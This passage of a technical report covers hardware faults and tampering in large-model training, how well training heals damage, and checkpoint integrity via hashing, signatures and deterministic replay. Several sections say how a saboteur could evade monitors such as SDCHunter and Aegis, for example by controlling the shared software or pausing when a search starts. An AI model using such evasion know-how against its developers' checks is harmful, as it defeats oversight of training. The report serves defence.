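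Standard diagnostic tests did little better at ByteDance. The manufacturer's tools found 30% of the defective GPUs, a popular stress test found 20%, and the best offline method found 37.5%. These tests run generic calculations, but the faults depended on the exact operation, number format and input values. Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats that models mostly use, and failed only in others. Many faults were also intermittent. Across all the defective GPUs, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 100% to one in 100 million, so a short test could easily miss the rarer errors. Temperature, clock speed and ECC error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

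The share of faulty machines that the standard tests catch also depends on which machines earlier screening has removed. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight faulty machines and caught two, whereas earlier work at ByteDance had reported a 70% detection rate. They attribute the gap to strict screening before training, which all eight machines had passed and which had already removed those with more easily detected faults.

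### What it costs to find the cause

Engineers at ByteDance usually suspected the software first, and often spent days or weeks investigating it before considering the hardware. Mitra and colleagues describe the same problem at Google. Suspecting the software first is only partly justified. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to users' code, but only 5 of 26 hangs and 1 of 4 cases of NaN, and attributed the rest to infrastructure.

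Zheng and colleagues estimate the cost of one defective GPU as a share of the computation in a full training run. The first column gives the chance per step that the fault visibly changes the loss:

| Chance that the fault shows | Damaged checkpoints | Retraining | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | about 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
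| 0.1% | 1 or more | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

Diagnosing a fault takes more computing time than retraining, because engineers have to wait for the fault to recur, while retraining only repeats the steps since the last good checkpoint. If the fault has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step, it takes about 1,000 steps on average to appear once, and diagnosis takes 19 times as much computing time as retraining. At 0.01%, diagnosis takes 192 times as much, or nearly three complete training runs.

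The diagnosis column rises exactly tenfold from row to row, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues calculated the lower rows from a formula. A developer would sooner discard a whole group of suspect machines than use three training runs to look for one GPU. Wan and colleagues' system discards such a group when quick tests fail. The table is therefore better evidence that rare faults are disproportionately hard to trace than of the resources developers have actually used to trace them.

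Reported search times are shorter. Salpekar and colleagues' investigations took several hours to several days. In one of them, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those parameters. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the GPUs behind one fault. Proving what is wrong with a chip takes far longer, often months at Google, and the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips Google returned. But training does not have to wait for that proof, because the developer only needs to know which machine to remove.

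### How ByteDance's replay tool works

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to shorten the search. It repeats the suspicious stretch of training using deterministic replay, in which healthy hardware produces bit-identical results, and looks for machines whose results differ.

Ordinary training is not deterministic. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order varies with processor timing and network conditions. Moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the order of additions and the pattern of communication throughout training. Zheng and colleagues found that this slowed training by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

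When a job crashes or its loss looks wrong, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. It reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, each of which trains a copy of the model on the same data.
2. It computes hashes of the numbers that pass between successive groups of layers and compares them across the halves. If they differ and it is unclear which half is wrong, a third copy on spare machines settles the matter.
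3. It removes the group of machines that disagrees, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint.
4. Away from the main job, it repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, comparing every layer. The first difference identifies the operation and the GPU that went wrong.
5. Engineers confirm the fault with the manufacturer's tools and, if those find nothing, by replaying the same workload many times.

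The first stage takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume within an hour. Finding the individual GPU takes up to another hour. Comparing hashes only between groups of layers slows the replay by less than 4%, whereas hashing every intermediate result would make it several times slower.

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, the tool had found 40 defective GPUs in production (the abstract calls them 40 incidents). They report that it detected 100% of confirmed cases, but this means little if ByteDance used the tool to confirm them. When they deliberately introduced errors, the tool detected 91%, after three steps on average, while monitoring the loss detected 16%, after 127 steps. It also seems unlikely that fewer than 100 steps could expose the rarest faults, so the one-hour figure probably describes the more frequent ones.

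SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong. An error that leaves the loss within its normal range would not trigger it.

### Looking for errors before anything looks wrong

Lei and colleagues' system, Aegis, runs continuously. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. Aegis compares fingerprints of the original and recomputed results, which should match exactly. It also checks a sample of matrix multiplications by computing the sums of their outputs in two ways, and repeats any suspicious calculation while the GPU is idle. These checks slowed training by 0.86%.

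Comparing repeated computations caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and the other checks caught six. As ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second. Other methods found only one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis does not cover. One of the faults was in memory, where one bit of a stored number changed between writing and reading without triggering an ECC alarm.

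Meta looks for bad hardware across its whole fleet, whatever the machines are doing. Fleetscanner tests servers during maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which programs fail unusually often, without running tests. Meta (2022) found that tests alongside normal work detected 70% of corruptions within 15 days, while tests during maintenance took about six months. It also found that only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%.

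These systems were first developed for ordinary processors and may be less effective for AI training. Hardware Sentinel detected 17.5% of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Meta warns that slightly wrong gradients can give an "illusion of progress" for weeks or months, while the cluster keeps running but the model does not improve as it should. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others cause lasting damage.

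### What accidental faults imply about tampering

A saboteur could exploit the habit of blaming software. Interference that comes and goes, as a faulty GPU's errors do, can make the victim spend far more on finding the cause than it lost in computation. Former ByteDance staff allege that an intern's interference had this effect in 2024, when engineers in three cities spent months searching for the cause.

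The same reasoning applies less well to stored weights. An altered checkpoint gives the same bad result every time, on any healthy machine. Replay would show no disagreement between machines, because they would all have loaded the same altered file. Engineers would then rule out the hardware and might go back to suspecting the software, but they could load an earlier checkpoint and see whether the problem disappeared. The enormous diagnosis costs in Zheng and colleagues' table come from waiting for a rare fault to recur, which isn't necessary with a damaged file.

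Hardware faults also give developers a commercial reason to install monitoring that could expose sabotage. An incident every week or so on a large cluster easily justifies slowing every training run by about 1%, which few developers would accept just to guard against an attack they had never seen. The checks detect wrong numbers whatever the cause. Aegis, for example, raised an alarm over a software bug that made the program overwrite memory it should not have touched. Developers are also finding causes faster, with the search falling from days to under an hour at ByteDance and from many hours to a few minutes at Google. A saboteur who counts on months of confusion is therefore relying on a weakness that the largest developers are already fixing for other reasons, though smaller developers may have no such tools.

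Monitoring that works against accidents may fail against an intelligent adversary. Zheng and colleagues assume that defective GPUs are rare and independent, and that at least one copy of the computation is healthy. They acknowledge that comparing copies cannot resolve cases where every copy is wrong in the same way. That is very unlikely by chance, but someone who controls the shared software could cause it, much as fast16 produced the same wrong answers on every computer it infected. That person might also be able to change monitoring tools such as SDCHunter and Aegis, since they are part of the training software. Developers who want these tools to detect tampering would need to keep them under separate control.

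A faulty chip also does not change its behavior when an investigation begins. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPUs, so removing those GPUs solved the problem, whereas an attacker can stop when a search begins and return by another route. An attacker can also pick the few weights that matter most, while the defect determines where hardware errors occur.

In other respects, accidental faults are harder to trace than tampering. A defective circuit leaves no record, and its errors can be as rare as one in 100 million replays. Someone who alters a file needs an account, permissions and a connection, any of which may appear in a log, and the altered file can still be compared with an older copy.

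## Whether continued training heals or compounds the damage

If nobody notices that a checkpoint is damaged, training resumes from it, and each later step changes the weights in ways that may repair the damage or compound it. An attacker who hopes to stay hidden for months needs the damage to compound, because going undetected for longer does not add to the harm if training is repairing it.

A damaged run can end in four ways:

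| Outcome | Resulting model | Training lost |
|---|---|---|
| Healed | Practically the same as without the damage | Almost none |
| Healed at a cost | As good, but only after extra steps | The extra steps |
| Different but equally good | Other weights, same quality | None |
| Lasting harm | Worse, however long training continues | Everything since the damage, or more |

Researchers cannot tell from the loss alone whether a model has healed or has become a different but equally good model. If an experiment is short, they can also mistake slow healing for lasting harm.

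### The case for healing

Training tends to correct errors because the software computes each gradient from the current weights, errors included. If a weight has moved to a worse value and the loss depends on it, the next gradients push it back.

Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, worked out how many extra steps this can take. Suppose that training is approaching a single best set of weights, that the current weights are a distance *r* from it, and that each step multiplies the distance by at most *c*, a number slightly below 1. Then, for a single disturbance, the argument is short:

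1. After *k* undisturbed steps the distance is at most *c*^*k* × *r*. It falls to a target ε after log(*r*/ε) / log(1/*c*) steps.
2. A disturbance of size *d* increases the distance to at most *r* + *d*, which happens if it points directly away from the solution.
3. From there, training needs log((*r* + *d*)/ε) / log(1/*c*) steps.
4. Subtracting the first number of steps from the second removes ε:

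extra steps ≤ log(1 + *d*/*r*) / log(1/*c*)

With *c* = 0.999, a disturbance a tenth as large as the remaining distance adds at most about 95 steps. One equal to the remaining distance adds at most about 690, and one ten times as large adds at most about 2,400. The number of added steps therefore grows much more slowly than the size of the disturbance.

The same disturbance sets training back by more steps later in the run, because *r* shrinks. In this example, *r* takes about 4,600 steps to fall to a hundredth of its value, and over that time the setback from a fixed disturbance could grow from 95 steps to 2,400. As expected, if *c* is exact, resetting every weight to its starting value sets training back by as many steps as the run has taken, just like deleting a run that has no backup.

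The formula gives a worst case. Qiao and colleagues tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, disturbing the weights once at step 50. Random disturbances added far fewer training steps than the maximum, while disturbances pointing directly away from the solution added nearly the maximum. Resetting a random share of the weights to their starting values added almost as many steps as those directed disturbances. The amount of training lost depends on a change's direction as well as its size, and a random change rarely has the worst direction.

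### Which assumptions large models break

Large language models have many separate regions of weights with low loss rather than a single best set, and a large enough disturbance can push the weights from one region to another. Qiao and colleagues note that their result does not apply in that case. The new region may be as good as the old one or worse, and the formula does not predict which.

Every large model is trained on random batches of data, and the distance also does not shrink by a constant factor under that kind of training. In Qiao and colleagues' sketch of this case, it can shrink in proportion to 1/*k*. Leaving aside the noise from the batches, a disturbance of a tenth of the remaining distance could then lengthen the whole run by up to 10%. For a run of 100,000 steps, that is up to 10,000 extra steps, compared with 95 if the distance shrank by a constant factor. Developers also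 usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which slows any correction further.

Healing also requires the damage to stop. If something disturbs the weights by Δ at every step, the worst-case distance never falls below *c*/(1 − *c*) × Δ, which is 999 Δ when *c* = 0.999. The damage stops after a one-off change to a stored file, but it continues if an intruder keeps interfering or nobody removes a defective chip.

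The formula shows why healing is plausible but cannot predict how long a large model would take to heal. Finding that out requires experiments, and most of the available ones involve arithmetic errors rather than altered files.

### Different weights, nearly the same loss

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues at Amazon and Harvard studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service because they silently computed wrong results. The researchers ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faults.

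Ma and colleagues first trained a model from scratch, using a design similar to Llama 3 8B. The loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no errors before step 450, and then its model quickly drifted too. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. They conclude that the errors only put training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss then drives the paths apart.

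The errors were harmless partly because they were small compared with the gradients. Some individual numbers were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the total error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a public model, on six sets of questions. On a reading comprehension set, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most of the faulty machines produced models within one percentage point of that. These models answered up to 6.2% of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine, an arbitrary choice that developers make in every run, changed slightly more answers (6.7%).

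But the loss spiked on three machines during this fine-tuning. On two of them the spike came midway, training recovered, and the model scored 90.3%. On the third, a spike came near the end and the finished model scored zero, compared with 56% before any fine-tuning. The same machine produced a normal model when fine-tuning on another set of questions. The most obvious explanation for the different results is that the third machine had fewer steps left to recover, though the spikes may have differed in severity. Little was lost even in that case, since the developer could repeat the fine-tuning from the original model.

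Later experiments at Amazon, with 12 faulty machines and a smaller model, linked the harm to how stable the training already was. With cautious settings, the worst result after 5,000 steps was a loss 0.17% above the healthy machine's. At ten times the learning rate, training diverged on one machine and ended noticeably worse on several others. The healthy machine got its best result at that higher rate, so developers have a reason to choose settings under which faults do more harm.

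Training was especially fragile at the start, during the warm-up, when developers gradually raise the learning rate. When the Amazon researchers started the same fast run from a healthy checkpoint saved after the warm-up, the worst faulty machine finished only 0.05% behind. With another combination of settings, the gap was still 1.2% when training started after the warm-up. A model with wider layers produced NaN values on one machine, and skipping the affected steps did not rescue the run.

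These results cover thousands of steps on single machines, whereas a large run has many more steps and uses thousands of machines. They show that arithmetic errors do not always make a model worse, but they do not rule out harm that takes longer to appear.

### What happens when faults recur

Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin deliberately introduced faults on a healthy GPU. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Only faults in exponent bits mattered, and their effect depended on whether they hit the forward or backward pass of a training step. In the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, faults mostly caused spikes that disappeared at once. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, went directly into the weight updates. The loss then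 rose over several steps, fell again, and settled slightly higher than before.

They varied how often one of these backward-pass faults occurred in the smallest model:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training absorbed rare faults almost completely. When every step was faulty, it had no chance to recover in between, as the theory predicts.

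In longer runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues introduced faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps. They also tested a remedy that monitored the size of the weight updates and recomputed the latest step when that size jumped suddenly.

| Model | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
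| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The unprotected runs ended with the loss that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. At the fault rates operators report from real fleets, this setback would be negligible. It is less clear whether the gap would have closed, because the faults continued to the end. In a separate test on the smallest model, nine consecutive faulty steps starting at step 500 left the loss 0.05 higher at step 1,000, so any healing was slow.

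Altenbernd and colleagues found that recomputing a single step removed nearly all the harm and slowed training by only about 1%. However, they switched the fault off during the recomputation, whereas a real defect might persist. Recomputing also would not repair an altered checkpoint, because the software would repeat the step from the same wrong weights.

The largest set of complete runs comes from Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*. They trained two small GPT-2 models 7,664 times with one of 16 GPUs permanently defective, taking the error patterns from simulations of the chip's circuits. Between 57% and 76% of the runs finished with a perplexity within 1% of normal, which is also how much healthy runs differed from one another. For the smaller model, with 124 million parameters, the results depended on the number format:

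| Format | Within 1% of normal | Finished, but off by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit float | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The least common result in every format was the one a patient saboteur would want, a run that finishes but is worse (middle column). It was somewhat more common in the larger model, at 13.8% in float16. Some of these runs were so much worse than normal that a developer would notice. With float16 and a fault at every opportunity, the median perplexity was 28.6, almost the same as the normal 28.5, but the worst 5% of runs ended at about 192 or higher.

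Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. But Tyagi and colleagues, contrary to the Berlin results, found that errors in the forward pass were harmful and errors in the weight gradients were nearly harmless. A likely reason is that they used 16 GPUs, which average their weight gradients before each update and so reduce one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Training on a single GPU has no such averaging.

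### Harm that the loss does not show

The size of a spike in the loss is a poor predictor of lasting damage. *TrainSDC* examined the largest change in loss during a run separately from the change at the end. In two models of about 130 million parameters, the effects of the faults that disturbed the loss most tended to fade, while some faults that barely disturbed it left the largest difference at the end. *TrainSDC* attributes this to errors that look minor when they occur but continue to affect later updates.

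This is the clearest evidence that damage can be both quiet and lasting, but it has limits. The test for a lasting effect was very sensitive, since healthy runs of one model differed by less than 0.0005 in final loss and any larger difference counted. The experiment also ended after about 800 steps for one model and 950 for the other, while faults were still occurring. The differences outlasted the spikes, but further training might have removed them.

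The same researchers corrupted ten numbers at a time in a billion-parameter model, more than 800 times, and its final loss rose by 0.017. Corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time made training diverge, which most developers would notice. Corruption between these two levels may cause serious damage that is still hard to notice.

Tyagi and colleagues found another hidden harm when they gave finished models two tests of language understanding. Some models whose perplexity had returned to normal scored lower than models trained without faults. A developer who watched only the loss would have counted them as recovered. The models had just 355 million parameters, and models that small do not do well on these tests, so large models may not lose ability in the same way. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test a recovered model on tasks before trusting it.

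### Damage to the optimizer state

Adam, the usual optimizer, both limits the harm from a wrong gradient and prolongs it. With common settings, it updates its two running averages like this:

*m* = 0.9 × old *m* + 0.1 × gradient

*v* = 0.999 × old *v* + 0.001 × gradient²

Suppose one weight receives a single enormous wrong gradient *G*. Then *m* becomes about 0.1 *G* and √*v* about 0.032 *G*. The weight moves by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, or about 3.2 learning rates, however large *G* is. It keeps moving in the same direction while *m* fades, for a total of about 32 learning rates. At 0.001, the highest learning rate Altenbernd and colleagues used, the total is about 0.03.

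The damage to *v* lasts longer. If *G* was 1,000 times the normal gradient, *v* becomes about 1,000 times too large and the weight's normal updates become about 32 times too small. With a decay factor of 0.999, *v* shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so it needs about 6,900 steps to return to normal. The Amazon researchers and *TrainSDC* used 0.95, which shortens recovery from the same *G* to about 210 steps.

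An infinite value in *v* never recovers, because 0.999 times infinity is still infinity. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen when they switched off gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that scales down the whole gradient if it is too large. One corrupted gradient made *v* infinite, the affected weights stopped changing, and training stalled. With clipping on, the run continued, but with repeated spikes.

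If the size of the gradient is infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by zero, and the model learns nothing from that batch. In a large run, one faulty GPU could waste the work of thousands of others in that step, although the next step could be normal.

An altered checkpoint can do more damage than a wrong gradient, because Adam does not limit how far someone can change a stored weight. Wrong averages in a checkpoint are less serious, because they fade at known rates if they are finite, and a developer who suspects them can discard them and accept a rough restart. Until they fade, a *v* that is too large only slows learning, but if *v* is too small or *m* is too large, the next updates move the weights too far, and that damage remains after the averages have recovered.

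### Losing whole layers

Some models have recovered from losing several layers at once. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied training on cheap rented computers that can disappear without warning. Each computer or group of computers holds a block of consecutive layers, and those weights are lost if the whole group disappears. Their software replaces the lost block with an average of the blocks on either side, weighted towards the one that is still learning faster, and training continues without loading a checkpoint.

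This works because neighbouring layers have partly similar functions, and because each layer adds to a running total, so a poor layer does not block the information passing through. Filling the gap with random numbers worked much worse. The first and last blocks are more specialised, so a second version of the method trains their neighbours to replace them.

They tested both versions on a model of 1.5 billion parameters with 24 layers in six blocks, and set the chance of losing a block at 16% per hour. By their own conversion of steps into hours, this means hundreds of losses over the run. The perplexities after 30,000 steps were:

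| Text | No losses | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 16.07 | 17.59 | 17.07 |
| Books | 13.32 | 14.58 | 13.46 |
| Questions and answers | 19.85 | 21.36 | 20.86 |
| Scientific papers | 12.25 | 13.33 | 12.46 |

The model recovered with only a modest setback, given how much was destroyed. In a model of 500 million parameters with a 5% chance per hour of losing weights, the second version reached the target loss in 355 hours, compared with 558 hours when training went back to a checkpoint after each failure. However, Blagoev and colleagues saved checkpoints only about every three hours, and a developer who saved them more often would lose less progress.

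Qiao and colleagues found a similar advantage in restoring only the lost weights from a checkpoint and leaving the rest at their current values. When a quarter of the weights were lost, this reduced the repeated work by 59% to 89% compared with restoring the whole model. Their models were small, and most were not neural networks.

Both methods depend on knowing which part is missing. After a partial deletion, the developer knows this immediately and can replace that part. After silent corruption, the developer must first find the damaged layers, and averaging neighbouring layers would make matters worse if those neighbours were damaged too. The experiments are therefore better evidence that partial deletion does little harm than that partial corruption does little harm.

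### When the damage happens

Tyagi and colleagues found that faults beginning at step 2,571 did more harm than faults beginning at step 5,142 or 7,713, even though earlier damage leaves more time for recovery and less completed training to lose. They attribute this to the instability of early training, which is consistent with the Amazon results on warm-up. But their faults were permanent, so those that began earlier also corrupted more steps. A single early change to a checkpoint could therefore be much less harmful than their comparison suggests.

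Late in a run, the weights are close to their final values, the learning rate is usually low, and few steps remain. Repairing a disturbance at that point takes more steps, which may be more than the schedule has left. The developer can extend the run, but has to notice the problem first.

Once training ends, nothing corrects an altered weight, so the model stays damaged until the developer replaces the file. Fine-tuning can repair some of the damage, but only where the model uses the affected weights to process the new data. Hidden triggers can also survive further training because ordinary data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does not correct the behaviour it sets off.

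The evidence shows that harm from a single change in the middle of a run does not always grow the longer the change goes undetected. Further training tends to correct small changes or lead to an equally good model, and changes large enough to do lasting harm often cause a visible spike, crash or stalled run. Harm would grow with time if a change moved the weights to a worse region without any visible sign, because every later step would be wasted. The experiments don't rule this out, but they have not demonstrated it in a large model.

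If a developer discovers the tampering late, continued training may already have healed the model, but this is hard to prove. Retraining from a clean checkpoint and comparing the weights wouldn't settle it, because tiny errors make two runs diverge even if the tampering did no harm. The developer has to either rely on tests of the model's behaviour or go back to the trusted checkpoint, which may undo far more training than the damage did.

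## What hashes, signatures and recomputation catch

A developer who discovers tampering late has to decide which checkpoint to go back to. If someone hashed every checkpoint and kept the hashes out of the intruder's reach, software can check in seconds whether a file has changed since it was hashed. Checking whether the file was correct when it was hashed is harder and requires rerunning some of the training.

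### Hashes, signatures, trees and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of a 14 GB file changes about half the bits of its hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, a developer can safely treat them as identical.

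Simpler checksums give less assurance. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, by default writes a 32-bit checksum (CRC32) for each record it saves. Random damage has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the CRC32 unchanged, which is good enough for detecting corruption from failing disks. But anyone who can rewrite the data can also update the checksum to match.

An intruder who alters a checkpoint can also replace a SHA-256 hash stored next to it. A digital signature makes the change detectable. The signer computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making a new one requires the private key, so an intruder without it cannot sign the altered checkpoint's hash.

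A model usually consists of many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list of all the files' hashes instead of signing each file. The software can then hash the files in parallel and split the largest ones into parts. It can also compute a single root hash that identifies the whole model.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is one way to compute a root hash. The software hashes each part of the checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. With 1,000 parts this takes ten rounds. If any part changes, so does the root. To check one part against the root, a verifier needs only ten other hashes, or 320 bytes, and doesn't need the other parts. If two copies of a checkpoint differ in one part, comparing their trees from the root down finds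 the differing part in ten rounds.

A valid signature does not show when somebody made it, or whether the same person later signed a different version. An append-only log can record both. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one. If someone signs a second version of the checkpoint from step 40,000 three weeks after the first, both signatures are valid, but the log has two entries for the same step. Someone who controls the only copy of a log could rebuild it from the altered entry onwards, so other people need to keep copies, or at least a record of the latest hash.

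### The cost of hashing

A single machine working at 1 GB per second would need nearly four hours to hash the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. If 1,000 machines split the work, each would hash 14 GB in 14 seconds. Pausing training to hash a checkpoint every hour would then take up 0.4% of the time, and even that pause is unnecessary because the machines can hash the saved copy while training continues.

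Hashing after every training step is harder, since a step may take less than 14 seconds. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for auditing fine-tuning that speeds up hashing by running it on the GPUs or other accelerators. The system divides each array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the combined results.

Storing full records is a bigger obstacle than computing hashes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording some or all of the weights, gradients, optimizer state and training data at every step, but expect this to cause major storage bottlenecks. For a run of 100,000 steps, saving a full checkpoint at each step would take 1.4 million TB. If each checkpoint were hashed in 1,000 parts, its hashes would take 32 KB, and those for the whole run would fit in 3.2 GB. A developer can therefore keep the hashes of every checkpoint long after deleting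 the checkpoint, and use them to verify any copy found later.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, not that it was correct at that time. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), which describes a system for locating failures in training, notes that when hardware is faulty, a checksum can confirm that the stored bytes match the captured ones, but not that the captured training state was numerically correct. If a defective GPU corrupts the weights before the software saves and hashes them, every later hash check of the unchanged file will pass.

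Within that limit, hashes are reliable. *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (2025) reports 1,600 trials in which researchers flipped bits in checkpoint files, overwrote stretches with zeros or cut the files short. A hash check detected 99.8% to 100% of the damage and raised no false alarms. The study was small and used only one type of computer, but a hash works the same way on any machine.

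*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a hash check used while training a model on computers around the world. The machines that generated text for training downloaded each new checkpoint in pieces and reassembled it. They computed its SHA-256 hash and compared it with the one from the machines that had updated the weights. They discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one if the hashes differed.

Hashes can also reveal a mix-up without any trusted record. Pythia is a family of public models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training so that others could study how models learn. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) hashed every checkpoint it used and required different training steps to have different hashes. The check failed for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where files labelled as one version held the weights of another. The files loaded normally, and their sizes did not reveal the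 error. If the publisher had signed the mislabelled files, the signatures would have been valid.

Errors can also arise while the software is saving. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, which trains coding models, describes checkpoint software that silently converted some optimizer settings to a different number format on one copy of the model. A hash of the saved file would have matched, because the conversion happened before the file existed. Poolside found the problem because it regularly hashes the weights on all the copies that train in parallel. These should be identical, but they had slowly diverged.

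Banerjee and Aarne note that weights change so often during training that there is no fixed hash to check them against. Poolside's method partly solves this problem by using parallel copies as references for one another. The same checks exposed a machine whose faulty arithmetic had produced enormous gradients. It had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs.

But copies still agree if they all start from the same altered file. When Poolside restarts training, one copy reads the checkpoint from storage and sends the weights to all the others. To catch an altered file, the developer has to compare its hash with one recorded when the software saved it.

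### Where errors enter and what catches them

The table covers the case where the developer hashes each checkpoint right after saving it and keeps the hash where an intruder cannot change it.

| Where the error enters | Does the recorded hash catch it? | What else a defender can use |
|---|---|---|
| Computation during training | No | Comparing parallel copies, deterministic replay |
| Live memory during training | No | Comparing parallel copies, deterministic replay |
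| Saving | Not if the error comes before the hash | Hashing the weights in memory before saving and again after a test load |
| Storage | Yes, at the next check | An intact copy to restore from |
| Backup | Yes, if someone checks the backup | Regular re-hashing and test restores |
| Loading | Only errors already in the file | Hashing the weights in memory after loading |
| Live memory while serving users | No | Regularly hashing the weights in use, then reloading |
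| Training code or data | No | Separate hashes of code and data, review by a second person |
| A change by someone authorised to sign | No, if that person can also replace the recorded hash | A second approver, an independent log, write-once copies |

A recorded hash can be used to detect changes to a file while it is in storage or moving between machines. An archived checkpoint, which may go unused for months, spends nearly all of its life this way. In an active run, the software soon loads or overwrites each checkpoint, so errors are more likely to come from the computation than from storage.

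The timing of the check also matters. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after creating it and to verify it immediately before loading it into memory. A backup that passed a check in January may have changed by March. If nobody checks the hash again until the backup is needed, the developer will discover the damage too late to avoid a delay, but in time to avoid training on a damaged model.

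Hashes cannot prevent deletion or repair an altered file, so a developer who detects a change still needs an intact copy.

### When the person making the change can sign

If an employee alters a checkpoint, computes the new hash and signs it with a valid key, every signature check will pass. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. This is one reason to sign early, although early signing does not help if the insider controls the signing.

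One standard safeguard is to separate duties, so that nobody can both change a model and approve the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise a new model before customers use it, and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. People cannot review every checkpoint of a run that saves one each hour, so software has to sign those automatically. Developers can then require human approval only for unusual events, such as replacing an existing checkpoint or resuming from an edited one.

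Independent keys help for a similar reason. The training system can sign a checkpoint when saving it, and the storage service can hash the file on arrival and sign with its own key. An insider would then need to control both systems to replace the file and its records. CoSAI also recommends considering certificates that expire quickly, because attackers who steal a long-lived key can keep signing malicious files.

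Write-once storage prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, along with copies in separate places and regular re-hashing, and the same measures suit checkpoints. Unlike a signature, a write-once copy protects against both deletion and later corruption. Keeping one 14 TB checkpoint a day for 90 days takes 1,260 TB, which is a lot but feasible for a project that can afford to train such a model. Ten machines, each hashing 1 GB per second, could re-hash the archive in 35 hours.

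All three measures have limits. Write-once storage keeps a checkpoint unchanged even if it was already wrong when it was saved. Two approvers may both rely on the same misleading test results. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, so a company's own separation of duties may not constrain them.

### Rerunning part of the training

To find out whether the numbers in a checkpoint were right when the software saved them, a developer can repeat the computation that produced them. Deterministic replay works as follows:

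1. During training, the software divides the run into segments. It records a hash of the full training state at each boundary, along with the code version, the order of the data and the random seeds.
2. Once the records are fixed, a verifier chooses some segments at random.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint on independent hardware and confirms that its hash matches the record.
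4. The verifier reruns the segment and hashes the result.
5. If that hash differs from the recorded one, at least one of the two computations was wrong, and a third run can show which.

The method requires the bit-for-bit reproducible training that Zheng and colleagues describe at ByteDance. Without it, the verifier has to accept small differences, so small errors can go undetected.

*OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, treats a run as a chain of segments, each starting from the state in which the previous one ended. If someone alters a checkpoint between segments, the state that training resumes from no longer matches the recorded end of the previous segment. Comparing hashes reveals the mismatch without any recomputation, so replay is needed only for errors that arise within a segment.

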